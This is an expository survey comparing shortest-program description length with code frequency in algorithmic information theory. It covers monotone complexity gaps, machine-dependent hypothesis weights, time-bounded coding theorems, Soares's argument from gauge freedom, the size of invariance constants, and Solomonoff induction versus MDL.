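An unbounded gap between the two measures has been proved for the beginnings of infinite sequences, but not for functions. The result concerns monotonic machines, which read coin tosses one at a time, print bits as they go, never erase anything, and need never halt. For a finite string x, let M(x) be the probability that the output begins with x. The corresponding description length, Km(x), is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x.

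These quantities differ from P(x) and K(x), which concern programs that print x and then halt. For a string of n zeros, Km stays below a constant and M stays above a positive constant for every n, because a fixed short program prints zeros forever. A program that halts after exactly n zeros must specify n, which takes about K(n) bits, and K(n) grows without limit as n increases.

Gács shows that for a string x of length n, K(x) exceeds -log2 M(x) by at most K(n) plus a constant. The proof uses the coding theorem for general weights. The values of M(x) for all strings of one length add up to at most 1. If we multiply each value by the probability P(n) of its length, the total over strings of all lengths is also at most 1. The products are approximable from below, so by the coding theorem x has a program of at most -log2 M(x) - log2 P(n) bits plus a constant, and -log2 P(n) equals K(n) up to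 a constant.

It is fairer to compare -log2 M(x) with Km(x), since neither requires the machine to stop after x. Levin conjectured that the two agree up to a constant, but Gács refuted this in 1983. According to *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, he showed that for every constant c, Km(x) exceeds -log2 M(x) by at least c for infinitely many strings x.

The reason cannot be the one that Lang gives for functions, because M(x) can be approximated from below. An algorithm can confirm that an output begins with x as soon as the machine has printed x. The difficulty is instead in fitting the codewords together. A machine that prints 0110 has also printed 0, 01 and 011, so the same coin tosses count towards the probability of all four strings. The values of M over all strings therefore add up to infinity, and there isn't room for a separate codeword for each string. A program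 for 0110 must also serve as a program for 01, and the construction must keep the codewords compatible as the strings grow, before the approximations to M show how the probability of 01 divides between 010 and 011.

The gap can grow only slowly. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* gives an upper bound of 2 log Km(x) plus a constant. If the shortest program is 1,000 bits long, that is about 20 bits plus the constant. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* shows that the gap is also at most the length of the shortest program for the number -log2 M(x), plus a constant.

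Gács's own lower bound grew with the length n of the string like a version of the inverse Ackermann function, which increases so slowly that it is practically constant. Day (2009), in *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability*, improved it to the order of log log n for infinitely many strings. He concludes that the two measures are "very different", but for a string of a million bits, log2 log2 n is only about 4.3. If the sequences use infinitely many symbols instead of just 0 and 1, the gap can grow like log n.

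Typical sequences don't show the gap either. If a sequence is random with respect to some computable probability distribution, the difference between Km(x) and -log2 M(x) stays below a fixed bound for all its beginnings x, though the bound may depend on the sequence.

Gács's theorem shows a gap for finite strings, which does not directly yield a gap for functions with infinitely many inputs. A function that assigns 0 or 1 to every natural number is an infinite sequence of bits, but M(x) includes the probability of every sequence that begins with x. A string can therefore be much more probable than the length of its shortest program implies, without any one of its infinite continuations being unusually probable. One commenter on Lang's post thinks Gács's proof can be adapted to functions, but has not checked this carefully.

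### Weights that depend on the universal machine

Lang applies code frequency to hypotheses about how an infinite sequence arises. Each hypothesis gives the probability that the sequence begins with any given string, and an algorithm can approximate these probabilities from below. A monotonic machine that reads coin tosses defines such a hypothesis. A universal machine reads a self-delimiting description of the monotonic machine from the tosses, then runs that machine on the remaining tosses. Lang defines the weight of a hypothesis as the probability that the tosses begin with a description of a machine that defines it.

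These weights can change by more than a constant factor when the universal machine changes. Lang learned the argument for this from Cole Wyeth. In a simple version, a second universal machine works like the original, except that every bit of a description must appear twice. A hypothesis with two 10-bit descriptions has weight 2 × 2^-10 = 2^-9 on the original machine. On the second machine, each description has 20 bits, so the weight is 2 × 2^-20 = 2^-19.

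Doubling the length of a description squares its probability. A sum of squares of positive numbers is never more than the square of their sum, so a hypothesis's new weight is at most the square of its old one. A weight of 2^-100 drops to 2^-200 or less, and a weight of 2^-1000 drops to 2^-2000 or less. Since there are infinitely many hypotheses and their weights add up to at most 1, some weights are arbitrarily small, and no constant factor covers the change for all of them.

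The second machine can still imitate the original by reading the doubled description of the original machine, followed by whatever the original would have read. The doubled description has a fixed length, so the probability M(x) falls by at most a constant factor for every string x. But Lang's definition depends only on the description that comes first. When the second machine imitates the original, the tosses count towards the hypothesis that the original universal machine itself defines, even if later tosses describe a more specific one.

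Lang shows by example that different weights can produce the same probabilities for sequences. Suppose one hypothesis is an equal mixture of two others. Giving all three a weight of 1/3 yields the same probability for every sequence as giving the two components a weight of 1/2 each and the mixture a weight of 0. The output probabilities, which universality fixes up to a constant factor, therefore do not determine the weights.

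The randomised machines that list sets avoid this problem because R(S) counts every run of tosses that ends up listing S, however the machine divides the run into descriptions and data. Shekhovtsov and colleagues call such a machine optimal if, for any other randomised machine, its probability of listing each set is at least a positive constant times the other machine's. The constant may depend on the other machine but not on the set. Any two optimal machines satisfy this condition relative to each other, so their probabilities differ by at most a constant factor. An optimal machine stays optimal when modified to require doubled descriptions, because the tosses may begin with the doubled description of the original machine and then continue as before.

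By the same reasoning, the code frequency of a function f, P(f), differs by at most a constant factor between two universal machines. When one machine imitates the other, the other machine's description followed by a program for f is itself a program for f. The dependence on the machine in Wyeth's example therefore comes from counting only the leading description.

A prior based on description length does not have this weakness. Lang numbers all hypotheses and gives hypothesis i the weight 2^-K(i). Since i is a finite object, changing the universal machine that defines K changes these weights by at most a constant factor. So no fixed relation between the two kinds of weights can hold for every choice of machines.

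Wyeth suggested to Lang that a Friedberg numbering might make the two measures agree. This is a list that an algorithm can produce and that contains every object of some kind exactly once. Such lists exist for the functions that programs can compute, including those that give no output for some inputs. A comment on Lang's post explains how such a list of hypotheses would help. A machine could run a program until it prints a number i and halts, and then simulate hypothesis i. The weight of a hypothesis would be the probability that a random program prints its number. Because the number is a finite string, the coding theorem would apply, and the weight would equal 2^-K(i) up to a constant factor. But the comment describes the existence of such a list of hypotheses as an unverified guess.

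For functions, where the list does exist, the construction would yield a language in which the two measures agree up to a constant. But the language would not be universal in the usual sense. If a fixed prefix could translate ordinary programs into it, we could check whether two sorting programs compute the same function by translating both and comparing the resulting numbers. No algorithm can do this for all pairs of programs. We therefore cannot infer from the agreement in this language whether the measures agree in ordinary programming languages.

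### Proved relations and open questions

In the table, h stands for the negative base-2 logarithm of the relevant probability, which is P, R or M depending on the object.

| Object | Proved relation | Open part |
|---|---|---|
| Finite strings, and functions with finitely many inputs when the machine receives a list of them | Description length and h agree up to a constant | None, though the constant depends on the machine |
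| Sets that a machine lists, finite or infinite | Description length is at most 2h + O(log h) | The best factor, which lies between 1 and 2 |
| Functions with infinitely many inputs | K(f) is at least h and at most 2h + O(log h) | Whether the gap is bounded by a constant, and the best factor if not |
| Beginnings of infinite sequences of bits | The gap between Km(x) and h is unbounded; it reaches the order of log log n infinitely often and is at most logarithmic in Km(x) | How fast the gap can grow between these limits |
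| Hypotheses weighted by the frequency of their descriptions | The weights can change by more than a constant factor with the universal machine | Whether a Friedberg numbering of the hypotheses exists |

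## Do they agree when programs must run in limited time?

The coding theorem for finite strings relies on a decoder that runs all programs in parallel. Lu, Oliveira and Zimand (2022) point out in *Optimal Coding Theorems in Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity* that nothing bounds how long this takes. No practical learner can use this decoder. A string might therefore be a common output of fast programs even though every short program for it is too slow to run or too hard to find.

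Complexity theorists study this question using samplers, which are algorithms that toss coins and output a string. A sampler is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the output's length n, such as n^3. One efficient sampler writes a program by coin flips, runs it for n^3 steps and outputs whatever it has printed. Results about all efficient samplers therefore cover code frequency among fast programs. They also cover functions, if the string lists a function's outputs on a finite list of inputs.

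If an efficient sampler outputs x with probability δ, a time-limited coding theorem should guarantee that x has a fast program of about log2(1/δ) bits. Whether anyone can prove this depends on how we count running time and whether the program may use random bits.

### Two ways to count running time

Levin's measure Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log2 t : p prints x within t steps }

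Doubling a program's running time adds 1 to its total, just as lengthening it by one bit does. A 20-bit program that takes 2^30 steps has a total of 50, while a 40-bit program that takes 2^8 steps has a lower total of 48. This weighting suits a search through all programs, because there are 2^i programs of i bits, and running each for 2^(k-i) steps takes 2^k steps altogether, whatever i is. Anyone who can recognise the right string can therefore find it in roughly k × 2^k steps if its Kt is at most k.

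*Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lu and Oliveira, 2022) illustrates the measure with prime numbers. The fastest known deterministic algorithm for producing an n-bit prime takes about 2^(n/2) steps. A program consisting of this algorithm and the number n is only on the order of log n bits long, but the upper bound it gives on the prime's Kt is about n/2. For a 1,000-bit prime, that bound is about 500, almost all of which comes from the running time.

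The other measure, K^t, fixes the time limit in advance. K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t(n) steps, where t is a function such as n^3. When t is a polynomial, this is the polynomial-time description length of x. A suitable universal machine can simulate any other machine with programs that are longer by a constant number of bits, but the running time increases from t to the order of t log t. Theorems about K^t therefore usually allow the time limit to grow somewhat.

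Frequency can also take running time into account. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, the subject of *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016), sums over programs but gives a program less weight the longer it runs. A simple weighting of this kind divides 2^-length by the running time t, which gives 2^-(length + log2 t). The program for x with the largest weight then contributes 2^-Kt(x), just as the shortest program for x contributes 2^-K(x) to ordinary code frequency.

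### The cost of storing coin tosses

Suppose a sampler tosses 1,000 coins and outputs x with probability 2^-40. Then 2^960 of the 2^1000 possible toss sequences lead to x. A program can store one of these sequences and run the sampler on it, which is fast but takes about 1,000 bits instead of 40.

The interval code used for known probabilities would need only about 40 bits. But decoding it quickly would require computing the total probability of all strings that come before a given string in some fixed order. An efficient sampler doesn't supply these totals, and adding them up directly would mean trying all 2^1000 toss sequences.

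Antunes and Fortnow proved that K^t(x) is at most log2(1/δ) + O(log n) for some polynomial t, assuming that some problem solvable in exponential time requires exponentially large circuits, even when the circuits contain certain powerful extra components. Such a problem would yield a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a long string that passes for random. The program could then store a short seed instead of the coin tosses. Lu and Oliveira consider a proof of this assumption far out of reach and warn that strong assumptions of this kind could be false.

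Hu, Lu and Oliveira, in *Equivalence Between Coding and Complexity Lower Bounds* (2026), explain why even a much weaker theorem has been hard to prove. Consider a sampler that almost always outputs the same n-bit string. With unlimited time, a program on the order of log n bits can identify that string by finding the sampler's most frequent output. One would at least expect the string's Kt to fall below n by an amount that grows faster than log n. They show that this holds for infinitely many n, for every such sampler, if and only if EXP ≠ BPP, which means that some problem solvable in exponential time has no efficient randomised algorithm. Most complexity theorists believe that EXP ≠ BPP, but nobody has proved it.

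The same inequality holds if and only if all efficient samplers satisfy a weak coding theorem, in which Kt(x) is at most (n/δ)^ε for every ε > 0 and infinitely many n. A bound proportional to log2(1/δ) + log n would imply a much stronger separation between deterministic and randomised computation.

### How shared random bits restore the theorem

The difficulty disappears if the program can use random bits that it doesn't have to store. The measure pK^t, which allows this, is the smallest k such that, for at least two thirds of all strings w of t(n) bits, some k-bit program prints x within t(n) steps when given w. We can picture a sender and a receiver who both see the random string w. The sender chooses a program that works with this w, and the receiver runs it.

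Lu and colleagues prove an almost exact coding theorem for pK^t without any unproved assumption. If a sampler runs for T(n) steps and outputs x with probability at least δ, then

pK^t(x) ≤ log2(1/δ) + O(log T(n))

where t(n) is a polynomial in T(n). For a polynomial-time sampler, the extra term is on the order of log n, compared with a constant when time is unlimited.

Their proof builds on one by Antunes and Fortnow, who first show that x has a short description if a random string is available, and then replace the random string with the output of a pseudorandom generator. The definition of pK^t already supplies the random string, so the second step and the assumption it requires are unnecessary.

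In the first step for the sampler with 1,000 tosses, w can contain two random strings a and b of 1,000 bits each. These define a list of 2^42 toss sequences, in which sequence number i is a × i + b, computed in a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements, here the strings of 1,000 bits). Each sequence on the list is uniformly random, and any two are independent.

Each sequence leads to x with probability 2^-40, so on average four sequences on the list lead to x. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its average, shows that the probability that none of them do is at most 1/4. If at least one does, the sender needs only 42 bits to give its number. The receiver computes only that sequence from a and b and runs the sampler on it once. The program must also contain the sampler and specify the lengths involved, which accounts for the extra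 term.

The 42 bits are useless without w, which would take 2,000 bits to store. But w is chosen without reference to x, and the same w works for most other strings too, so it can't contain a description of every string. Whatever the time limit, and for any k, the fraction of n-bit strings with pK^t below n - k is at most on the order of 2^-k.

The relation also holds in the other direction. A sampler can pick w, a length k and a k-bit program at random, then run the program on w. The sampler outputs x with probability at least 2^-pK^t(x), up to a factor polynomial in n. Frequency among efficient random computations therefore matches pK^t up to a term of order log n, if we allow polynomial increases in running time.

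Lu and Oliveira report that, under standard assumptions about hard problems, K^t and pK^t also differ by only order log n when K^t gets polynomially more time. A deterministic program without the shared bits can then be almost as short as one that uses them.

### Programs that toss their own coins

A third kind of program tosses its own coins and prints x with probability at least 2/3. The measure rKt is the smallest value of length plus log2 of running time among such programs. Lu and Oliveira (2021), in *An Efficient Coding Theorem*, proved the first unconditional time-limited coding theorem, which bounds rKt(x) by a constant multiple of log2(1/δ) plus O(log n). Lu and colleagues then reduced the multiple to 2:

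rKt(x) ≤ 2 log2(1/δ) + O(log n + (log log(1/δ))^2)

The factor 2 reflects the decoder's running time. The decoder runs the sampler on the order of 1/δ times, which produces a list of strings that very probably includes x. The codeword must then single out x from this list, but the encoder has no access to the decoder's coin tosses, which determine the other strings on it.

To deal with this, the construction gives every string a large set of possible codewords. For any list of the relevant size, one can assign each string almost all of its codewords without assigning any codeword to two strings. The encoder picks one of x's codewords at random, and the decoder finds the string on its list to which that codeword is assigned. When δ is 2^-40, the codeword has about 40 bits and the decoder takes about 2^40 steps, which adds another 40 to rKt.

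Researchers do not yet know whether rKt(x) is always close to log2(1/δ). Lu and colleagues prove such a bound under an assumption about how hard exponential-time problems are. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) reports that no coding theorem with the optimal length is known for efficient samplers in general when the program must finish in a fixed polynomial time.

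Quantum computers may need less time. *Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* (2026) proves a coding theorem for quantum samplers with the optimal description length and a running time on the order of the square root of 1/δ. For δ = 2^-40, that is about a million steps, ignoring constant factors. The paper leaves a polynomial-time version as a conjecture.

### Finding a short program

A short, fast program may exist even if no one can find it. In the example with shared bits, the sender may have to try all 2^42 toss sequences on the list. By contrast, the encoder for rKt runs in polynomial time when given x, the sampler's code and δ, but its decoder is slow.

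A cryptographic assumption implies that no efficient encoder can improve on the factor 2. The assumption is that some pseudorandom generator stretches m-bit seeds into much longer strings, and that distinguishing its outputs from random strings takes almost 2^m steps, about as long as trying every seed. Each output has probability at least 2^-m. Any code needs at least about m bits for typical outputs, so an encoder with a total clearly below 2m would have to produce codewords that decode in far fewer than 2^m steps.

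One could then test any string by encoding it and checking whether the decoder recovers it within that time. Many of the generator's outputs would pass, but almost no random strings would, because few of them have short descriptions. This test would break the generator faster than the assumption permits. The argument rules out efficient encoders, but short descriptions may still exist. Each of the generator's outputs has one, the seed that produces it.

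*The program is still there, and searching for it obeys a conservation law* (2026) makes only the weaker assumption that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. It constructs strings of N bits that all have fast programs of about √N bits, yet no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding a fast program of even N/2 bits. At this scaling, a million-bit string would have a fast program of about 1,000 bits, but a polynomial-time search would almost certainly fail to find one of even 500,000 bits. The encoder for rKt could still find a codeword of about 1,000 bits, though decoding it would take about 2^1000 steps.

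### What carries over to learning

The coding theorem for pK^t applies directly to any learner that efficiently draws a function at random, for example by drawing a neural network's weights at random. Suppose the function it draws gives a particular list of answers on a fixed list of inputs with probability 2^-40. Then a fast program of about 40 bits plus overhead can reproduce those answers, given the inputs and shared random bits. The overhead includes a description of the sampling procedure, which may be large, and the result does not cover the function's answers on other inputs.

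The theorem does not require a learner to look for a short program, so it is only an analogy to say that a learner which generalises well must have found one. The theorem also does not provide an efficient way to use the prior for prediction. A learner could keep drawing random fast programs until one fits the examples, but if the fitting programs have a total probability of 2^-40, this takes about 2^40 draws on average.

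*Learning with Simulators* (2026) presents a method that approximately samples from a time-limited universal distribution. The paper distinguishes this from computing the probabilities that the distribution assigns, which, roughly speaking, can be done efficiently if and only if one-way functions do not exist. If they do not exist, an efficient algorithm could also learn to predict any sequence generated by a time-limited process, according to a result of Hirahara and Nanashima that the paper describes.

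Lu and Oliveira's survey describes a related result for learning from labelled examples. If randomised algorithms can efficiently solve typical instances of every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, then they can also learn any function computed by a polynomial-size circuit, provided an efficient sampler supplies the example inputs. The proof uses an algorithm that estimates pK^t. Examples labelled by a small circuit tend to have a lower pK^t than the same inputs with random labels, and an algorithm that can tell the two apart can be converted into a learner. But the assumption would also rule out one-way functions, which much of modern cryptography depends on.

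If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn all functions computed by small circuits, but efficient algorithms may still learn the functions that people care about in practice. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) note in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that more restricted learning tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms. They consider it possible, but not established, that some of these results can inform practical methods.

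## Does a bounded difference between the measures matter?

For finite strings, description length exceeds frequency complexity by at most a constant. In *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, Soares accepts this bound but still prefers frequency. He argues that the physical world looks simpler by frequency than by shortest program, and that even a small constant allows a noticeable difference. Many readers of the post concluded from the bound that the choice between the measures hardly matters.

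### Arbitrary conventions in physics

In Soares's example of the three-dimensional scene, the bits spent on arbitrary conventions cancel out in the code frequency. He finds similar conventions in physics. A program that simulates a universe obeying special relativity must fix an origin, the directions of the axes and a state of motion that counts as rest. The laws take the same form under any of these choices. Storing the particles' positions relative to each other could avoid the need for an origin. Soares replies that the program must still go through the particles in some order, and that modern physics involves many more arbitrary choices, which physicists call gauge freedom.

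In electromagnetism, for example, physicists compute the electric and magnetic fields from quantities called potentials, and infinitely many choices of potentials give the same fields. The magnetic field is the curl of the vector potential A, where the curl measures how A circulates around each point. The gradient of a function has zero curl, so for any smooth function Λ of space and time, A + ∇Λ gives the same magnetic field as A. A matching change to the scalar potential keeps the electric field the same too.

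In quantum mechanics, the wave function of a charged particle assigns a complex number to each position. Changing the potentials in this way rotates the angle of that number in proportion to Λ at that position, and all observable predictions stay the same. Choosing a gauge therefore means choosing an angle for every point in space and time. Soares notes that this freedom depends on the electromagnetic field, whose particles are photons. Without the field, rotating the angles differently in different places would visibly disturb the electrons.

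He warns repeatedly that his grasp of gauge theory is "tenuous". He had mostly studied the equation for a single particle and was unsure how the angles apply to several. Readers confirmed his guess that the wave function picks up one rotation for each charged particle.

The argument is weaker where it infers from the many possible gauges that the shortest program is long. If a simulation stores an arbitrary 8-bit angle for each of a million points, the gauge takes up 8 million bits. But a program can fix the gauge by a rule. Physicists often require the divergence of A to be zero, meaning that A has no sources or sinks, and such a rule needs only a short piece of code. The shortest program would contain that code rather than the 8 million bits.

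### One program for all the conventions

A single program can save nearly all the bits that arbitrary choices, such as the order in which particles are listed, seem to add. Suppose a program lists the positions of 1,000 particles, using 30 bits for each, or 30,000 bits in all. The same arrangement can be listed in 1000! different orders, which is about 2^8529. Measured by frequency, these lists together count as much as one program of about 21,471 bits.

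A single program can come close to this length. If we ignore order, there are about 2^30000 / 1000! arrangements, so we can number them and store the number of the right one in about 21,471 bits. A short routine converts the number back into positions. The two measures then differ by little more than the length of that routine.

Readers of Soares's post described a similar program for gauges. It applies the laws of physics to every combination of gauge and starting state in parallel, then groups the combinations that produce the same observations. Larger groups get shorter codewords, as in the proof of the coding theorem. The program stores the codeword for one group, such as "cluster 657", instead of a gauge number with about forty digits.

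This requires an algorithm that can recognise members of the same group. No algorithm can do this for programs in general, but one seems feasible for gauges if the observations are finite. The gauges together can still be more probable than the single program, but only by a factor that depends on the length of the grouping routine.

### How much evidence a small constant allows

Soares answers that a bounded difference can still be large enough to notice. If the constant is, "very generously", 10 bits, a cluster of long programs can be up to 1,024 times as probable as the best single program. In some worlds, one short program would supply 99% of the total probability, while in others it would supply only about 0.1%. Soares thinks our world is closer to the second kind, and uses a factor of 512 as an illustration.

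A factor of 512 would be strong evidence for the prior based on frequency. Someone who at first considered the two priors equally credible would end up 99.8% confident in it. But nobody has measured this factor, because that would require knowing the length of the shortest program for the physical world and the combined probability of all the other programs for it.

The factor also has to be larger for our world than for most others. Suppose there are only two possible worlds, with weights of 1/8 and 1/16 by shortest program, and 1/2 and 1/4 by frequency. Frequency gives each world four times as much weight, but once the weights are scaled to add up to 1, both priors give the worlds probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so observing either world provides no evidence for one prior over the other. Programs for almost any world involve arbitrary conventions, so pointing to the conventions in ours doesn't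 show that its factor is larger than most.

In some programming languages, the factor is the same for every finite string. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, describe an example suggested by J. Miller. On this machine, every string has exactly one program of each length from its shortest length L upwards. Its code frequency is therefore

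2^-L + 2^-(L+1) + 2^-(L+2) + ... = 2^-(L-1)

so its frequency complexity is always exactly one bit below its description length. After scaling, the two priors are identical, and no finite observation could favour either.

Miller's machine is optimal, meaning its description lengths exceed those of any other prefix-free machine by at most a constant. It is not universal in the stricter sense that it can run any other machine's programs once a fixed prefix is added to them. On a universal prefix-free machine, code frequencies are never powers of 2, so this exact pattern cannot occur. Still, the example shows that the evidence Soares sees in physics depends on the programming language as well as on physics.

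### What the choice changes in the theory

Some readers objected that specialists already knew Soares's main point. One had learned it as a basic fact in a university course on algorithmic information theory, and worried that others would mistake the post for an outsider's improvement to the field. Another suggested that the observation about arbitrary conventions might be new, but the first reader thought it was obvious too. The first reader agreed that the post was correct.

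Soares had also conjectured that many theorems in the field would become cleaner if they used frequency. He now doubts that the difference between the measures explains as much of the theorems' awkwardness as he first thought, because a bounded difference makes it easy to convert between them.

Lang compares the two approaches in more detail in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*. The probability M(x) that a universal machine's output begins with x is a weighted average of the probabilities ν(x) under the various hypotheses ν about the sequence:

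M(x) = the sum of w(ν) × ν(x) over all hypotheses ν

When the weights w(ν) are code frequencies, this equation is exact and follows almost directly from the definitions. Weights based on description length require a second universal machine to measure the complexity of each hypothesis's index in a list, and they satisfy the equation only up to a constant factor. Lang adds that the proof for these weights would also work for many other weights that are approximable from below, so it gives no special reason to choose description length. He cites a textbook result that a clever choice of the two machines makes the equation exact, but he is unsure whether that choice has an independent justification.

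Weights based on description length are nevertheless easier to use in proofs. They are stable under a change of universal machine. They can also be approximated from below, which is probably not true of the frequency weights of hypotheses. Among priors with this property, description-length weights give the best general error bound, up to a constant. Lang finds frequency weights more natural but concludes that description-length weights are probably the better basis for further theory.

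Commenters asked why the weights matter if both sets produce the same M up to a constant factor. Lang at first called the difference practical, because a learner that puts all its weight on a mixture of two hypotheses can't shift weight between them as data come in. He later withdrew the word, because the mixture's predictions change just as they would if the learner could shift the weight. A commenter pointed out that some designs for idealised agents use the weights directly, so the difference could affect their behaviour, though this may be a defect of those designs.

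### How large the constants are

In 1965, Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a universal machine without some arbitrariness. He expected reasonable choices to give complexities that differ by "hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands of bits". The complexity of *War and Peace* would then be well defined for practical purposes, but the complexity of a short string would not.

Levin proposed a specific measure in 1977. According to Bauwens and colleagues, he expected it to differ from other natural measures by at most a few hundred bits, and thought that some version might reduce this to several tens. He pointed out that complexity often appears in an exponent, where only differences of tens of bits are acceptable. Nobody seems to have used his measure since, in theory or in practice.

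John Tromp obtained explicit numbers using combinatory logic, a minimal programming language. His universal program has only 425 bits. He also proved that the description length of a pair of strings x and y is at most K(x), plus the length of the shortest program for y when given the shortest program for x, plus 1,876 bits. For strings of a hundred bits each, this constant is far larger than the description lengths being compared.

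The constants seem to be even larger for everyday programming languages. Switching languages can lengthen a description by roughly the length of an interpreter for one language written in the other. Bauwens and colleagues recall that an interpreter or compiler for a language such as Pascal could fit into several kilobytes on early home computers, and from this they roughly estimate the constants at 10,000 to 100,000 bits.

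These figures mostly concern changes of language, but they also suggest how large the constant in the coding theorem might be. That constant is essentially the length of the decoder, which could plausibly be a few hundred bits in a very compact language. If it were 300 bits, the theorem would allow a cluster of programs to be about 10^90 times as probable as the shortest one. The actual gap may be much smaller, because the proof only sets an upper limit.

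Such constants are harmless in theorems about very long strings, where the error terms absorb them, but they matter a great deal in statistics. Bauwens and colleagues discuss how to decide whether 1,000 bits came from a fair coin. A fair coin gives every sequence probability 2^-1000, so low probability alone cannot show that the coin is unfair. Their rule multiplies the probability by 2^C, where C is the complexity of the sequence, to account for the other sequences that would have looked equally simple.

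If the sequence has a complexity of 900 bits in one language, the result is 2^-100, which is overwhelming evidence against a fair coin. In another language, its complexity might be 1,000 bits, and the result would be 1, which is no evidence. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of using any specific complexity measure as a formal standard of statistical proof, for example in court.

One can also design a language to make selected constants small. Suppose we want the description length of A(x) never to exceed that of x by more than one bit, where A is some algorithm. Starting from a machine U, we define a new machine V:

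V(1p) = U(p)

V(0p) = A(V(p))

We can change the language so that putting a 0 before a program for x gives a program for A(x). Old programs then need a 1 at the front, so description lengths rise by at most one bit. Bauwens and colleagues use 10-bit prefixes to do the same for about a hundred operations. This makes selected theorems more precise, but the language's designer chooses which operations get short prefixes.

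### The search for a natural language

The choice of language can change the complexity of a single string by any amount. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller considers a string s of a million random bits, which has a probability of about 2^-1000000 on a simple universal machine. He defines another machine that outputs s when its input is 0 and works like the simple machine after reading a 1. On this machine, s has a probability of more than 1/2. The new machine is also universal, so the theory gives no reason to reject it.

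*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* proposes looking for languages that are natural in some technical sense and not tailored to particular strings.

Any string, however random it looks, has a short description in some language. To address this concern, Müller tried in this 2008 paper to make "natural" precise using how easily machines can imitate one another. In his example, a contrived machine can imitate a simple one after reading a single bit, but the simple machine needs about a million bits to imitate the contrived one. If random input turned universal machines into one another, contrived machines might therefore come up only rarely.

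Müller models this as a random walk among universal machines. After reading a bit of input, a machine behaves like some other machine on the rest, so choosing each bit by coin toss leads from one machine to another. If the walk settled into long-run frequencies, each machine's frequency could serve as its weight, and the weighted average over all the machines would give every string a probability that did not depend on any one of them.

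But the walk does not settle. Müller constructs an endless series of universal machines M1, M2, M3 and so on. Machine Mi reads i bits and then behaves like the next machine in the series, unless all i bits are 0, in which case it behaves like an ordinary universal machine. The probability of staying in the series forever is

(1 - 1/2) × (1 - 1/4) × (1 - 1/8) × ... ≈ 0.289

Because the walk can drift away and never return, the long-run frequency of every machine is zero. Some smaller collections of machines have stable frequencies, for example if a certain string of bits resets every machine in the collection to the same universal machine. But then the result depends on which collection is chosen.

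Müller gives a more general reason to expect such attempts to fail. We can encode the state of a gas as a string by listing the particles' positions and then their velocities, or the other way round. A computable relabelling of strings converts one encoding into the other, but the two strings may have different complexities. Applying the relabelling to the outputs of every machine in a collection produces another collection with equally good mathematical properties. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants will face this ambiguity. *Law without law* (2017), a later work on deriving physics from algorithmic probability, accordingly fixes an arbitrary universal machine and relies on the weaker fact that changing machines makes at most a constant difference.

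Despite the relabelling argument, people can still choose a language for other reasons, such as a short interpreter. Soares suggests that we can learn something from physics about the language in which it is simple, namely that adding a new kind of particle adds less complexity in that language than breaking a symmetry does. But if we choose the language to make physics simple, we can't use the simplicity of physics in that language as independent evidence for a measure.

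### A truth table of 128 bits

Constants of this size make the coding theorem uninformative about small functions. A Boolean function of seven inputs has a truth table of 2^7 = 128 bits. Every such function has a program that contains the table and looks up the answer. If the lookup instructions take 40 bits, no function of seven inputs has a description length above 168 bits.

Suppose the constant in the coding theorem is 300 bits and a function has a frequency complexity of 20 bits, which makes it very common among random programs. The theorem guarantees a program of at most 320 bits, but the lookup program is only 168 bits long. The function's description length could therefore be anything from 20 to 168 bits, and we would expect a length near 168 for a table with no pattern.

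The theorem is equally uninformative in the other direction. If a function has the maximum description length of 168 bits, the theorem implies only that its frequency complexity is at least 168 - 300 = -132 bits, which is already certain because frequency complexity is never negative.

A change of language can also make any chosen table simple. For a random-looking 128-bit table r, we can define a new language that runs each program as before but flips the bits of any 128-bit output wherever r has a 1. A program that used to print 128 zeros now prints r. Translating between the languages requires only r and some short instructions, so the length of a table's shortest description changes by at most 128 bits plus a small overhead. That is within the few hundred bits that Kolmogorov was prepared to accept, yet r is now as simple as the constant zero function was before.

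The same constant matters less as the number of inputs grows:

| Inputs | Length of the truth table | A 300-bit constant relative to the table |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 bits | 234% |
| 10 | 1,024 bits | 29% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 bits | 0.03% |

With 20 inputs, the theorem can separate highly regular functions from typical ones even if the constant is several thousand bits, but with seven inputs, researchers have to measure on a particular machine whether the functions that come up often also have short descriptions.

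## Which measure gives better predictions and guarantees?

For predicting sequences, it usually matters little whether a learner weights hypotheses by their frequency among programs or by their description length. It can matter a great deal whether the learner averages over all hypotheses that fit the data or uses only the best one. With averaging, total error grows at most linearly with the description length of the true hypothesis, while the error from using only the best hypothesis can grow exponentially with that length.

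### Averaging over programs or choosing one

Solomonoff induction averages over every program whose output agrees with the data so far, giving each a weight of 2^-length. The probability of a next symbol is the share of the total weight held by programs that predict it. A simple form of the minimum description length (MDL) principle instead finds the shortest program that agrees with the data and predicts whatever that program prints next.

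In *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, Soares gives an example in which one 4-bit program predicts 0 and three 5-bit programs predict 1. Averaging their predictions, with shorter programs weighted more heavily, gives 1 a probability of 0.6, even though the shortest program predicts 0. Soares uses the example to correct the belief that Solomonoff induction concentrates on the hypothesis with the shortest program.

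If random coin flips generated the program behind the data, 0.6 is the correct probability. But nobody knows that they did, so a learner needs a guarantee that also holds when the true program is one that coin flips would be unlikely to produce.

### Solomonoff's bound

The averaging learner predicts with the mixture M(x), the sum of each hypothesis's probability ν(x) times its weight w(ν). The weights add up to at most 1. If the true hypothesis μ is among the hypotheses, M(x) is at least w(μ) × μ(x), because the sum includes that term and the others can't be negative. The bound follows from this inequality.

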